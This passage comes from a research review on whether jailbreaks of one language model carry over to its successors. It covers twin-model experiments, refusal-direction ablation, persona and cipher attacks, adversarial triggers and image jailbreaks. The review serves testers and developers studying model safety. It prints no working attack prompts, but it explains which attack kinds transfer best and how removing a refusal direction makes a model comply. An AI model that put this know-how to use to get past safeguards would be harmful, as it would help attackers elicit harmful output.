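| Rewording of the request | Suppressed | Present | Better recognition of disguised requests |
| Hiding the request in computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Better recognition of harm in code, and a reliable link to refusing |

The second row is hard to explain with the single-direction account, which implies that a strong refusal signal should be enough to make the model refuse. Chua and colleagues also looked at activations while the models were writing their answers, and found that signs of harm reappeared even for requests that hadn't seemed harmful at first. By then, the model was already committed to complying. As with assistants A and B, the parts were present but one of them acted too late.

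A refusal rate can't show which of these steps has failed. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that an attack might prevent a model from recognising harm, or might stop it from acting on harm it has recognised. The first problem calls for more or better safety data, and the second calls for repairing the link between recognition and refusal. The study's attempt to tell the two apart by looking inside the model failed, so they may be hard to distinguish in practice.

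### When two models have the same mechanism

A tester who finds the cause of a jailbreak in version N may want to know whether version N+1 has the same mechanism. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways in which mechanisms in two models might correspond. The examples in the table apply these five ways to refusal.

| Kind of correspondence | What the models have in common | Example for refusal |
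|---|---|---|
| Functional | Some component in each does the same job | Both have something that turns recognition of harm into a refusal |
| Developmental | The component appears at a similar point in training | It appears during the same stage of post-training |
| Positional | It is in a similar place | It is in the late layers of both |
| Relational | It interacts with other components in the same way | In both, it receives its input from whatever recognises harm |
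| Configurational | It has a similar geometric form in the weights or activations | Similar directions represent refusal in both |

Models can match in some of these ways and not in others. Each part of Assistant A does the same job as its counterpart in Assistant B, but the parts are related to one another differently in the two models, so the cipher works on only one of them.

Trott tested two of the correspondences on Pythia, a family of small research models. He used four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and nine models of each size that differed only in their random seed. He studied a very simple component, an attention head that attends to the token immediately before the current one, and measured how strongly each head did this at 16 points during training.

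These heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens, whatever the random seed. Their development curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier, and theirs ended up more specialised. The heads' position varied much more than their timing. In the smallest models, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others, and there was little consistency in layer between model sizes.

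A tester who knew where a component sat in one Pythia model could therefore look in the wrong layer of its twin, but would have a good idea of when the component had formed. It is hard to know how far this applies to refusal. Every model learns to look at the previous token, as expected, because doing so is useful for almost any text, whereas refusal comes from later training that differs between developers. Trott also measured only where the heads directed their attention, not how they affected the model's predictions. Research that compares refusal itself across pretraining runs is more relevant to jailbreaks.

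### Different parts, same behaviour

Philosophers call a behaviour *multiply realisable* if different mechanisms can produce it, as when pigs and cats get rid of phenol by different reactions. If refusal is multiply realisable, a successor may refuse the same requests as its predecessor but fail under different conditions. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) similarly distinguishes explanations that are only behaviourally faithful, because they match a model's outputs, from those that are faithful as explanations, because they also follow its internal steps.

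It can be hard to identify those steps even in one model. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) used networks so small that the researchers could list every candidate explanation of how they computed simple logical functions. In every case, several explanations fitted. More than one circuit could reproduce a network's behaviour, and more than one algorithm could match its internal activity. Large language models may be different, but two accounts that fit version N equally well may imply different outcomes in version N+1.

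Networks also contain more than one route to the same result. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, disabled single attention layers in a language model as it recalled facts, and found that another layer would compensate, although nobody had trained the model to cope with missing parts. This *self-repair* makes the parts of a mechanism harder to identify, because disabling an important one may have little visible effect.

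Backup parts can also be hard to detect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for eight known backup heads among the attention heads of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Disabling heads one at a time in the intact model hardly distinguished the backups from other heads, with a score of 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Once the primary heads were disabled, the score rose to 0.94. Each backup would have failed a simple version of Craver's test, since changing it made little difference to the behaviour while the primary heads were working. Craver and colleagues offer their test only as sufficient evidence that a part is relevant, so a part that fails it may still belong to the mechanism.

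If refusal or compliance has backups too, a developer could weaken the component that a jailbreak relied on and find that another component does the same job in the successor. This may not happen often. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes that it is still unclear why models can repair themselves and which components are likely to compensate. It also notes that the standard ways of disabling a component act with different strengths on different data, so results from different studies may not be comparable.

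Using one model's internals to make safety claims about a later model depends on two assumptions. The first, *fixity of structure*, is that the relevant structure stays stable enough as models become more capable for researchers' methods to keep finding it. The second, *reliability of extrapolation*, is that this structure can reliably support safety claims. A new kind of network could violate the first assumption by making the old methods useless.

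The second can fail even when the weights don't change. Suppose a developer puts version N inside an agent system that splits large tasks into small ones and gives them to the model separately. A harmful project might then arrive as a series of requests that each look harmless. The refusal mechanism would be the same, but none of these requests would trigger it.

Chua and colleagues found the same separation between harmfulness and refusal, both before and during the answer, in all five model families they tested. If it appears in models from different developers, it will probably appear in many successors too. But models that share this broad similarity can still differ in how reliably one step leads to the next.

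### Is a match in function enough?

Multiple realisability matters less if a prediction doesn't depend on the details that vary. Trott largely accepts the objection that two circuits are the same if they do the same job, whatever their position or history. A functional match is probably the only correspondence strictly necessary for saying that two circuits do the same thing, though the others add information and confidence. In the invented example, someone predicting whether the cipher will work needs to know whether decoding comes before checking, but not which attention heads do the decoding.

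This reply works only if the functional match holds under the conditions of the attack. Assistants A and B behave identically on every request except harmful ones in cipher, so a tester who compared them on thousands of ordinary prompts would conclude that they were functionally the same. Jailbreaks tend to be unusual inputs, which is where two mechanisms that normally agree are most likely to differ. A tester therefore has to compare both the individual steps and the final replies on prompts that resemble the attack.

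Testers can do some of this without access to the weights. A tester could give version N+1 the old persona prompt to see whether it complies, then ask separately whether the request inside the prompt could cause harm. If the model complies with a request that it describes as harmful, the failure resembles the one Chua and colleagues found in persona attacks, and other personas may work too. If it describes the request as harmless, the more likely problem is that it failed to recognise the harm. The model's answer may not match its internal judgement, particularly if the jailbreak affects that answer as well.

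How closely the two models' mechanisms must match also depends on the jailbreak. Knowing that the successor's link between recognising harm and refusing is still weak may be enough to predict that some persona will work on it. Predicting whether an odd string found by automated search will work probably takes more than a match in the broad order of steps.

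## How much depends on sharing a pretraining run

A successor built on its predecessor's base model inherits most of the parts that produced the old failures, while one pretrained from scratch has to form its own, which may do the same jobs differently. To measure how much this matters for jailbreaks, Chang and colleagues gave 150 small models the same safety training and compared pairs whose exact relationship they knew.

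### Twins and other relatives

The base models came from DataDecide, a public set of models for comparing pretraining data. It covers 25 *data recipes*, or ways of choosing, filtering and mixing text. For each recipe, Chang and colleagues took three base models with a billion weights each, trained on 100 billion tokens and differing only in their random seed. They then post-trained each of the 75 base models twice, changing only the order of the training examples.

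Any two of the resulting models share a pretraining run, only a data recipe, or neither. Chang and colleagues call two models from the same run "MZ twins", after monozygotic (identical) twins.

Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. Of these prompts, 1,212 have one of 300 harmful requests inside one of 91 human-written templates, and the other 2,000 come from the WildJailbreak collection. Because the safety training included public jailbreaks, Chang and colleagues dropped any prompt that largely overlapped with the training data.

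Chang and colleagues corrected the correlations between vulnerability profiles for sampling noise. For example, in one group of twelve models, twins had a raw correlation of 0.930 and each profile had a reliability of about 0.945, which gives a corrected correlation of 0.984. They also retrained all twelve models from the same base models, with the examples in the same order, to see whether a change in their computing setup mattered. Each retrained model should have been almost identical to the original. The raw correlation was only 0.945, but the corrected one was 0.9999, which is good evidence that the correction works.

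### Which jailbreaks work

The table gives the main results. The last column shows how often a template that beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model lost to it on the other model.

| What the two models share | Correlation of profiles | Carry-over rate | Template leads reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and recipe | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
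| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Changing the pretraining run lowers the correlation by 0.173, and changing the recipe as well lowers it by only another 0.032. The run mattered more in all 25 recipes, although Chang and colleagues had predicted that the recipe would matter at least as much. Even the least similar twins had a correlation of 0.966, higher than the 0.857 for the most similar models from different runs of one recipe.

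Models that share neither run nor recipe still correlate at 0.779, partly because some templates are strong against every model and some requests are hard for any model to refuse. Chang and colleagues estimated both effects and subtracted them, leaving only how unusually well or badly a template works with a particular request. On that measure, models from the same run still correlate at 0.946, but models from different runs of one recipe correlate at only 0.421. A shared run therefore matters most for predicting whether an exact prompt will work on another model.

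Sharing a pretraining run matters for templates too. The template that works best on one model is also the best on its twin in 67% of pairs, but on a model from another run of the same recipe in only 27%, which is still far better than picking one of the 91 templates at random. Some of these changes in the best template are between templates with close scores, since each score comes from only 5 to 24 prompts. But even a lead of more than 20 points reverses in 8.9% of comparisons between runs, compared with 0.05% between twins.

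The automated judge misses many refusals. Because twins often write nearly identical replies, it could make the same mistake on both and overstate how alike they are. In the replies that two of the authors labelled by hand, the raw correlation was 0.635 between twins and 0.479 between models from different runs. That difference of 0.156 is smaller than the 0.203 found using the judge's labels for the same replies.

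The hand labels could also be biased, because one of the two labellers was an author who had registered the prediction they were testing. When the two disagreed, the final label matched that author's in 214 of 332 cases. But twins were also more alike in each labeller's original labels, by 0.144 and 0.124. The judge probably exaggerates the effect somewhat, but is unlikely to have created it.

### What a known jailbreak is worth

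The figures that Chang and colleagues report imply that about 22% of prompts reliably break a typical model. If a prompt reliably breaks one model, the chance that it reliably breaks another with a different pretraining run and recipe is 59%. If the two models are twins, the chance is 75%. So about 37 of the 53 percentage points that separate a twin's 75% from the original 22% don't depend on sharing a run or a recipe.

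This makes old jailbreaks useful against a successor even if the developer pretrained it from scratch, at least when the safety training stays the same. It also qualifies the finding that the run matters more than the data. The run accounts for most of the difference in which prompts work on each model, but the models still have a good deal in common.

A quarter of the reliable prompts fail to carry over even between twins. Most of these failures are minor, since a prompt fails if its success rate slips even slightly below the 90% threshold, which can happen by chance. Across 240,825 comparisons between twins, only one prompt worked at least 90% of the time on one model and at most 10% of the time on the other. Such reversals happened about once in 480 comparisons between runs of the same recipe, and once in 260 between different recipes.

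Chang and colleagues also looked at the 10% of prompts that worked best on each model. The model's twin complied with these prompts 99.4% as often as the model itself did, compared with 93.1% for a model from another run of the same recipe and 91.9% for a model from another recipe. A developer who pretrains a successor from scratch but reuses the old safety data should therefore expect attacks to rank differently, and perhaps to be slightly weaker, but should not expect the strongest old attacks to stop working.

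### Running the same seed again

Twins share a seed as well as a base model, so their similarity might come from the seed. Chang and colleagues tested this by pretraining one of the base models twice more, from the same starting weights and with the text in the same order.

The reruns still came out different because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, and the order affects how they round the result. In a short test, the weights of two such runs differed by a few parts in a million after one training step. These differences grow during training. By the end of pretraining, the first rerun's weights were 94% as far from the original's as those of a run with a different seed.

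The jailbreaks that worked had diverged almost as much. After post-training, models from different runs with the same seed correlated at 0.844 on average. Under the same recipe, the correlation was 0.814 for models from runs with different seeds and 0.985 for twins. The new hardware and software don't seem to have caused the divergence, because the two reruns shared both but were hardly more similar to each other (0.851) than the first rerun was to the original (0.839).

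Chang and colleagues also trained two hybrids, each combining the starting weights of one run with the text order of another. The correlation was 0.822 between models that shared only starting weights, 0.822 between models that shared only text order, and 0.823 between models that shared neither. With so few base models, a small effect could go undetected.

These results rule out the seed as the main reason that twins break on the same prompts. Twins share a finished base model. If a successor uses the same data, code and settings as its predecessor but doesn't start from the old weights, a tester has little reason to treat the two as twins.

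### How often a model breaks

The overall jailbreak rate depends less clearly on the pretraining run. The data recipe accounts for 49% of the variation in this rate, with a margin of error from 12% to 70%. Using a second judge's uncorrected labels, the recipe accounts for only 23% and the run for 49%. Both probably matter, but it is unclear which matters more.

A test of one model is a poor guide to the effect of its pretraining data. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, the order was the reverse of the one given by the six-model averages in 23% of cases. A single model's jailbreak rate typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.4 percentage points on the judge's scale. A developer who filters the pretraining text more strictly might see the next model's jailbreak rate drop by three points, but pretraining again on the old text could have produced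 a drop of that size by chance.

An extreme change in training data can also affect which prompts work. One recipe keeps only the 3% of documents that a filter for educational text ranks highest. Its models had an average correlation of 0.647 with those from other recipes, while every other recipe averaged at least 0.748. By the judge's labels, its models were also the easiest to jailbreak.

### Refusal inside separately pretrained models

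Models from different runs could be vulnerable to different jailbreak prompts because they refuse in different ways. Chang and colleagues looked for the refusal direction in twelve models from three runs of the same recipe. For each model, they took the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless instructions.

Twins had almost the same direction, with a similarity of 0.947 out of 1. For models from different runs, the similarity was about zero. Removing a model's own direction raised its compliance with plainly worded harmful requests from 22–30% to 80–98%, but removing the direction found in a model from another run had almost no effect.

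The directions are more alike than this suggests. Two networks can represent the same information with their internal axes turned differently, just as two maps can show the same town with north pointing different ways. Chang and colleagues fitted a rotation that lined up one model's activations with another's on the same text, and applied it to the first model's refusal direction. The rotated direction passed their preset test in 11 of 12 models, and removing it had on average 90% of the effect of removing the model's own direction.

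The rotated direction seems to function like the target model's own direction but differs from it geometrically, and Chang and colleagues don't claim that the two are the same. In some of the models, the fit relied heavily on the formatting text that surrounds every prompt, so it may show less about how the models represent the requests themselves.

Even if the models refuse in a similar way, they break on different prompts, partly because a given prompt triggers the refusal signal more strongly in one model than in another. Chang and colleagues showed this by adjusting a model's refusal signal as it answered each prompt, so that its strength matched what the same prompt produced in a model from another run. This made the two models' vulnerability profiles more alike, closing 49% of the gap between the usual similarity across runs and the similarity between twins. When they assigned the other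 model's values to the wrong prompts, the profiles became less alike.

The experiment covered one recipe and changed one number per prompt at one layer, so the source of the other half of the difference is unknown. But it shows why testers can't predict which old prompts will work on a successor just by finding "the same refusal mechanism" in it. A tester with access to the weights would learn more by measuring how strongly each prompt triggers refusal.

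### When the safety training changes too

In the main experiment, post-training varied only in the order of its examples. Real successors usually get new safety training as well, so the twins are more alike than most successors and their predecessors. Chang and colleagues tested the effect of different safety training in a smaller experiment. For one recipe, they replaced the safety examples used in fine-tuning with an equal number from other public collections and left the rest of post-training unchanged.

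| What the two models share | All prompts | Templates written by people | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run and safety data | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.987 |
| Safety data, but not run | 0.814 | 0.773 | 0.854 |
| Run, but not safety data | 0.558 | 0.821 | 0.390 |
| Neither | 0.470 | 0.684 | 0.339 |

They had predicted that two models from the same run with different safety data would be more alike than two models from different runs with the same safety data. Instead, changing the safety data lowered the correlation more (to 0.558) than changing the run did (to 0.814). Among models that all had the new safety data, those from the same run were again much more alike (0.966) than those from different runs (0.788). A shared run is therefore a good sign that the same jailbreaks will work on two models if they had the same safety training, but a much weaker sign if they didn't.

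The result also depends on the kind of jailbreak. For the templates written by people, sharing a run still mattered slightly more than sharing safety data. Almost all of the unexpected drop came from WildJailbreak. The original safety data included nearly 50,000 examples from WildJailbreak's training set, and the replacement data left them out. Perhaps safety training largely determines which jailbreaks work among the kinds it covers, while the pretraining run matters more for other kinds. One data swap in one training recipe is too little to establish this pattern. If it holds, testers could use it, because developers often know which kinds of attack they trained against.

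The swap also lowered the average success rate in the main recipe from 0.49 to 0.25 by the judge's labels, although Chang and colleagues had expected it to rise. Many old jailbreaks would therefore have become less reliable even if their ranking had stayed the same.

A vulnerability profile might also help outsiders tell whether a successor uses its predecessor's base model, which developers often don't disclose. When only the order of the post-training examples differed, Chang and colleagues always matched a model to its run among all 75, and 50 random prompts were enough in 98% of attempts. After the change of safety data, they still matched all twelve models using every prompt, but by thin margins, and with 50 prompts succeeded only 14% of the time. A commercial successor may differ from its predecessor by much more than one set of safety examples, so this method could easily miss a shared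 base.

### Would larger models behave the same way?

The largest models tested have a billion weights, far fewer than commercial assistants, and it is unclear how the effect of sharing a run changes with size. In the main recipe, the gap in correlation between pairs of twins and pairs from separate runs was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at a billion, which might suggest that the run matters less in larger models. But if only harmful answers count as successes, the gap grows from 0.064 at the smallest size to 0.165 at the largest. Neither trend is enough to estimate the gap for a leading model. Repeating the study at larger sizes would be expensive because it requires several complete pretraining runs on the same data.

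Other work on random seeds mostly concerns overall rates. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), two fine-tuning seeds of Qwen3-8B differed by at most 2.3 percentage points in how often they answered harmful requests unsafely, but by up to 8 points in how often they refused harmless ones. A Llama model's resistance to four kinds of attack was stable across three seeds of Chua and colleagues' safety training. Results varied more in *ufakzeka-1* (2026), where three seeds of one training recipe for a much smaller Turkish model produced 46, 30 and 59 failures on the same identity test.

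None of these comparisons shows whether the *same* prompts succeed with each seed, so stable overall rates don't contradict Chang and colleagues. Similar general performance doesn't contradict them either. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) examined ten pretraining seeds at each of five model sizes and found that language modelling was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. But two runs can predict text about equally well and still have different weaknesses, so a successor that matches its predecessor's benchmark scores won't necessarily be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks.

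Two models that share most of a pretraining run may still behave differently. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) compared branches of a single run that differed only in the last 1% of their pretraining text. According to Chang and colleagues, the branches had similar refusal behavior after fine-tuning but different refusal behavior after the same full post-training. If a developer pretrains an old base model a little further on recent text before post-training, the successor may therefore resemble its predecessor less than their shared pretraining suggests.

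### Descent as evidence

Biologists have long relied on relatedness to extend findings from model organisms, such as the fruit fly, to other organisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) describes a growing philosophical debate about what justifies choosing one organism to represent others. Levy and Currie argue that inferences from model organisms are empirical extrapolations, often based on shared ancestry and sometimes supported by other evidence. In their view, theoretical models, such as equations for predators and prey, instead support conclusions about their targets through explicit, known analogies.

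A tester can predict that a jailbreak will survive because the successor has the same base model, without knowing how the jailbreak works. The tester only needs to know that the successor probably inherited whatever made it work. LaFollette and Shanks's warning about common descent still applies, since related systems can differ in the part that matters for the prediction. But Chang and colleagues created related models of known closeness, gave them the same training and measured how much the relationship improved the prediction, which toxicologists can't do.

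Sharing a pretraining run made models considerably more alike when they also had the same safety training. But models from the same run with different safety data were less alike (0.558) than models with the same safety data but different runs and recipes (0.779). A tester who knows only that a successor shares its predecessor's base model therefore has a reason to replay the old jailbreaks, but not to assume that 75% of them will carry over.

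Jailbreaks can transfer between models that don't share a pretraining run. More than half of the reliable jailbreaks carried over between models that shared neither a run nor a recipe. Those models had the same architecture and post-training, which probably explains some of the overlap. But jailbreaks also transfer between models from different developers, and *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* links this to similarities in how the models represent ordinary text.

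## How much depends on similar internal representations

If jailbreaks transfer because models represent text in similar ways, a tester could learn something about which old jailbreaks will work on a successor without sending it a harmful request. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* tests this idea on 20 open-weight models. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) describe the method in an earlier version, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*.

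### Measuring strength and similarity

The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had between 500 million and 70 billion weights. Angell and colleagues applied each of 33 kinds of attack to each of 313 harmful requests, which made 10,329 prompts, and collected ten replies to each prompt from every model. A judge scored each reply from 0, for a harmless or irrelevant answer, to 1, for a fully harmful and helpful one.

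A jailbreak's *strength* on a model is the average of its ten scores, and its *success* is the highest of them. If one reply scores 0.9 and the other nine score 0, the strength is 0.09 and the success is 0.9. For nearly one prompt in five, at least one reply scored 0 and another scored 1, so a single reply would have been an unreliable measure. In a later talk, Angell (2026) said that even ten replies were "nowhere near enough" to catch rare failures.

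A model's *representation* of a prompt is the list of activations it computes for that prompt at some layer. To compare two models, Angell and colleagues gave both 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded the activations four-fifths of the way through each network. In each model, they linked every instruction to its 100 nearest neighbours, the other instructions with the most similar representations. They measured the two models' similarity as the number of links found in both, divided by the number found in at least one.

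The table shows an invented case with four instructions and one neighbour each.

| Instruction | Nearest neighbour in model A | Nearest neighbour in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bake bread | Bake a cake | Bake a cake |
| Bake a cake | Bake bread | Bake bread |
| File a tax return | Set up a rent payment | Set up a rent payment |
| Set up a rent payment | File a tax return | Bake bread |

Three links appear in both models and five appear in at least one, so the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. The measure depends only on which instructions are neighbours, so it works even if the two networks differ in size or their internal axes are rotated differently. With 100 neighbours per instruction, a similarity of 0.28 means that the models share about 44 of them on average, and 0.5 means about 67. Few of the real model pairs scored above 0.5.

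### Does similarity predict transfer?

For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues measured how well a jailbreak's strength on one model (the source) predicts whether it succeeds on the other (the target). Their score is the probability that a prompt that jailbreaks the target was stronger on the source than one that doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. They calculated the score with each model as the source and averaged the two results.

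More similar pairs of models tended to have higher scores, and no highly similar pair had a low one. High similarity is therefore a reason to expect that the strongest old jailbreaks will be the most likely to work on the new model. Because some dissimilar pairs also had high scores, low similarity isn't a reason to expect those jailbreaks to fail.

Angell described the correlation as loose. It was tighter among models with at least 14 billion weights, which might suggest that representations matter more as models grow. But only six of the 20 models were that large, which gives just 15 pairs. Angell and colleagues also chose to measure similarity at the layer where it best predicted transfer, so the correlation may be weaker for a new set of models.

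Models from the same family were more similar than models from different families, perhaps because they share training data or because one learned from the other's outputs. Similarity might therefore predict transfer only because it reflects a shared history. Angell acknowledged in the talk that similarity could be a proxy for something else.

### Making two models more similar

To test whether similarity causes jailbreaks to transfer, Angell and colleagues changed how similar the models' internal representations were. In each of three pairs of models from different families, they trained a student model on a teacher model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. The training data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests. The researchers added about 5,000 of the student's own refusals, because training on harmless answers alone tends to weaken a model's safety training.

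After training, the similarity between a Qwen student and its Gemma teacher had risen from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in 100 to about 59. It rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student then succeeded more often on the teacher, as did new attacks that the researchers developed against the student by automated search.

This is better evidence than the correlation, because each pair's architectures and pretraining stayed the same. But besides similarity, distillation also changes how the student writes and which requests it refuses, and transfer and similarity did not rise and level off together.

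Transfer rose for the fixed set of jailbreaks because distillation changed which of them were strong on the student. The teacher stayed the same, so they worked no better on it than before, but success on the student became a better predictor of success on the teacher. Suppose 100 prompts break the student and 40 of them also break the teacher. If the student learns to refuse 50 prompts that never worked on the teacher, transfer rises from 40% to 80%, although no prompt has become more effective.

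In one example from Angell's talk, a well-known persona jailbreak was very strong on a Qwen model but not on a Llama model. Distilling the Llama model into the Qwen model made the jailbreak much weaker on the Qwen model. An audience member asked whether this robustness came from the Llama model or was a side effect of further training, and Angell replied that the evidence couldn't settle the question.

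The experiment suggests that a successor trained partly on its predecessor's outputs may share its weaknesses even if every harmful answer is filtered out. The evidence is indirect, because Angell and colleagues measured transfer from student to teacher, while someone testing old jailbreaks on a new model needs to know about transfer from teacher to student. The effect may also be small within a product line. When they distilled one Llama model into a smaller one, the similarity between the two models' internal representations hardly changed, perhaps because the models already had so much training in common.

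### Why personas transfer better than ciphers

Persona attacks transferred far more often than ciphers. According to *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, this is because attacks in natural language exploit representations that models share, while ciphers rely on quirks of individual models.

Differences in the models' abilities could explain part of the gap between persona and cipher attacks, since the smallest of the 20 models may have been unable to read some of the ciphers. Persona attacks were also the most successful kind overall, and attacks that work better on the source model are more likely to transfer. A fairer comparison would use personas and ciphers of equal strength, on models that can all read the ciphers. A successor can usually read whatever its predecessor could, so the gap may be narrower between versions of one product than among these 20 models.

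### Attacks that hardly transferred

*Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025) found much less transfer. It studied triggers, strings of often meaningless text that an automated search finds and an attacker adds to a request. Zou and colleagues had reported in 2023 that such triggers work on many models, including commercial ones. Meade and colleagues reproduced part of that result, then tried triggers from the same source models on 13 open models. Six of the 13 had learned to refuse partly from preferences between pairs of responses. For those six, the average increase in the rate of harmful replies was close to zero.

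Triggers didn't even transfer reliably between the 7-billion-weight and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2's chat model. Triggers found on the larger model raised its own rate of harmful replies by only four percentage points on average, so there was little effect to transfer to the smaller one. This fits Angell and colleagues' finding that a jailbreak's strength on the source model affects how well it transfers. Meade and colleagues claim only that the usual searches don't reliably find triggers that transfer to such models, not that no trigger could.

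Triggers transferred better to several models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example conversations. The kind of safety training therefore seems to matter a good deal, although data and model size may also have contributed. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* suggests that transfer is a consequence of similar representations "rather than a fragile byproduct of safety training", which is hard to reconcile with this result. Similar representations and safety training probably both affect transfer.

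Meade and colleagues trained a Llama 2 base model on replies from the finished Llama 2 chat model. The copy refused most plainly worded harmful requests, as the original did. But an automated search quickly found triggers that raised the copy's rate of harmful replies by at least 40 percentage points, when the same search had made no progress against the original. A successor distilled from its predecessor could likewise pick up its ordinary refusals without its resistance to attack.

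Transfer can also be easier in one direction than in the other. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 triggers on each of four models. Triggers from a Llama model worked better on a Qwen model, which had weaker safety training, than the Qwen model's triggers did on the Llama model. A similarity score is the same in both directions, so it can't predict this difference, and averaging the results from both directions hides it. A tester who replays old jailbreaks on a successor with stronger safety training is working in the harder direction.

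Image jailbreaks transferred worst of all. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025) studied more than 40 models that accept both images and text. They adjusted images until each one jailbroke the model or models under attack, whatever the request. The images had little or no effect on other models, even those that shared a language model or image-processing component with the models attacked.

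"Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models" reports partial transfer in only two settings. One was between models with the same pretraining and starting weights but slightly different vision-language training data. The other was between checkpoints from one model's training. So even an attack very specific to one network can survive a small update. A successor that is a later checkpoint of the old model is at some risk from such an attack, while one that only reuses a component may not be.

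### Words, images and rotated axes

Why should text transfer when images don't? Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose that it depends on whether an attack changes the input that models share or acts on one model's internal representation. They start with a simple network:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

A network can represent an input x as φ(x), a list of H numbers, and use a list of weights w to turn that representation into an output. A second network can compute exactly the same outputs from a representation whose axes point in different directions. If an attacker changes x, both outputs change by the same amount, so the attack transfers perfectly.

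Suppose the attacker instead adds a list of numbers, δ, directly to the representation. The first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), where Q is the rotation that relates the two sets of axes. If w and δ are both (1, 0) and Q is a quarter turn, the first output changes by 1, but Qδ is (0, 1), so the second output doesn't change.

If the rotation is random, the attack is as likely to push the second network's output the wrong way as the right way. On average, the size of its effect is roughly √(2/(πH)) times that on the first network, where H is the number of values in a representation. The 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model uses representations of 4,096 values, so the effect would be about 1.2% as large.

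Every model receives a written jailbreak as text, but many vision-language models use a *projector* to convert an image into activations for the language model, and each model learns its own projector. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* (2026) therefore treats an image attack as an attack on the representation. This also explains Schaeffer and colleagues' two exceptions if closely related models have similar projectors, which seems likely.

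Gupta and colleagues tested the idea on language models with attacks that feed numbers directly into the network instead of words. The attacks mostly failed to transfer between independently developed models, but they transferred consistently among 13 variants of one Llama model (the original and checkpoints from three kinds of further fine-tuning). The variants' activations were nearly parallel, with an average similarity above 0.9 out of 1, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models.

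This similarity measure depends on which way the axes point, unlike the one Angell and colleagues used. When Gupta and colleagues tried a measure that ignores rotation, the variants scored above 0.99, but some independent pairs scored as high or nearly as high. To predict whether an image attack will still work after an update, a tester should therefore check that the axes match. For persona attacks, which use ordinary text, comparing the arrangement of neighbours may be enough.

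The theory guarantees transfer only between networks that give the same output for every input, which isn't true of two models that refuse different requests. Even when Gupta and colleagues used text triggers against vision-language models, a single trigger's success rate on new models ranged from 0% to 100%. Meade and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with the theory, under which text attacks can transfer but don't have to.

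The studies also measure transfer differently, so the same results can seem to conflict. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 old prompts on a successor and only ten work, all of them among the 20 strongest on the source. Angell and colleagues' measure would give a nearly perfect score of at least 0.99, because strength on the source predicted the successes well. Counting harmful replies would give a success rate of 1%, suggesting that the old jailbreaks hardly transfer.

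### Predicting vulnerability from ordinary behaviour

Outside testers usually can't see a commercial model's activations, but they can compare its replies with those of other models. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) compared 79 models this way in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*. They sent every model the same prompts and converted each reply into a list of numbers that reflects its content. They then used these numbers to place models with similar replies close together in a space, and predicted a new model's jailbreak rate from the known rates of nearby models.

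Harmless prompts worked about as well for predicting how easily a model breaks as prompts from a typical harmful category, so a model's ordinary replies contain some information about its vulnerability. The predictions were also mostly better than assuming that a new model will have the average rate of its developer's other models, as someone might if they knew only the product name.

The most accurate predictions also used attack results. Helm and colleagues combined the comparison of replies with the results of 50 test prompts, instead of the full 2,622, and identified the most vulnerable quarter of models with a score of 0.94 out of 1, where random guessing would get about 0.25. But 84% of the weight in those predictions came from counting how many of the 50 prompts had worked. The comparison helped most when there were few results to count. With five prompts, it scored 0.67 on its own,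 against 0.59 for counting.

Helm and colleagues also compared 100 versions of one Gemma model that differed only in their system prompts, and found jailbreak rates ranging from 22% to 80%. A tester who compared two products' weights, or their activations without the system prompts, could find them identical and miss a difference that large.

These predictions concern a model's overall rate, so a tester can't use them to identify which old jailbreaks to worry about. They also depend on finding similar models, and a much more capable successor might not closely resemble any of those in the study, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

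### Comparing a successor before attacking it

A developer can measure how similar a new checkpoint is to the old model using only harmless instructions. This partly avoids the extrapolator's circle, because the developer learns something about the successor without already knowing which jailbreaks work on it. The developer must still assume that similarity and transfer are related in this pair of models as they were in earlier pairs, which is simple induction again, applied to pairs of models instead of to jailbreaks.

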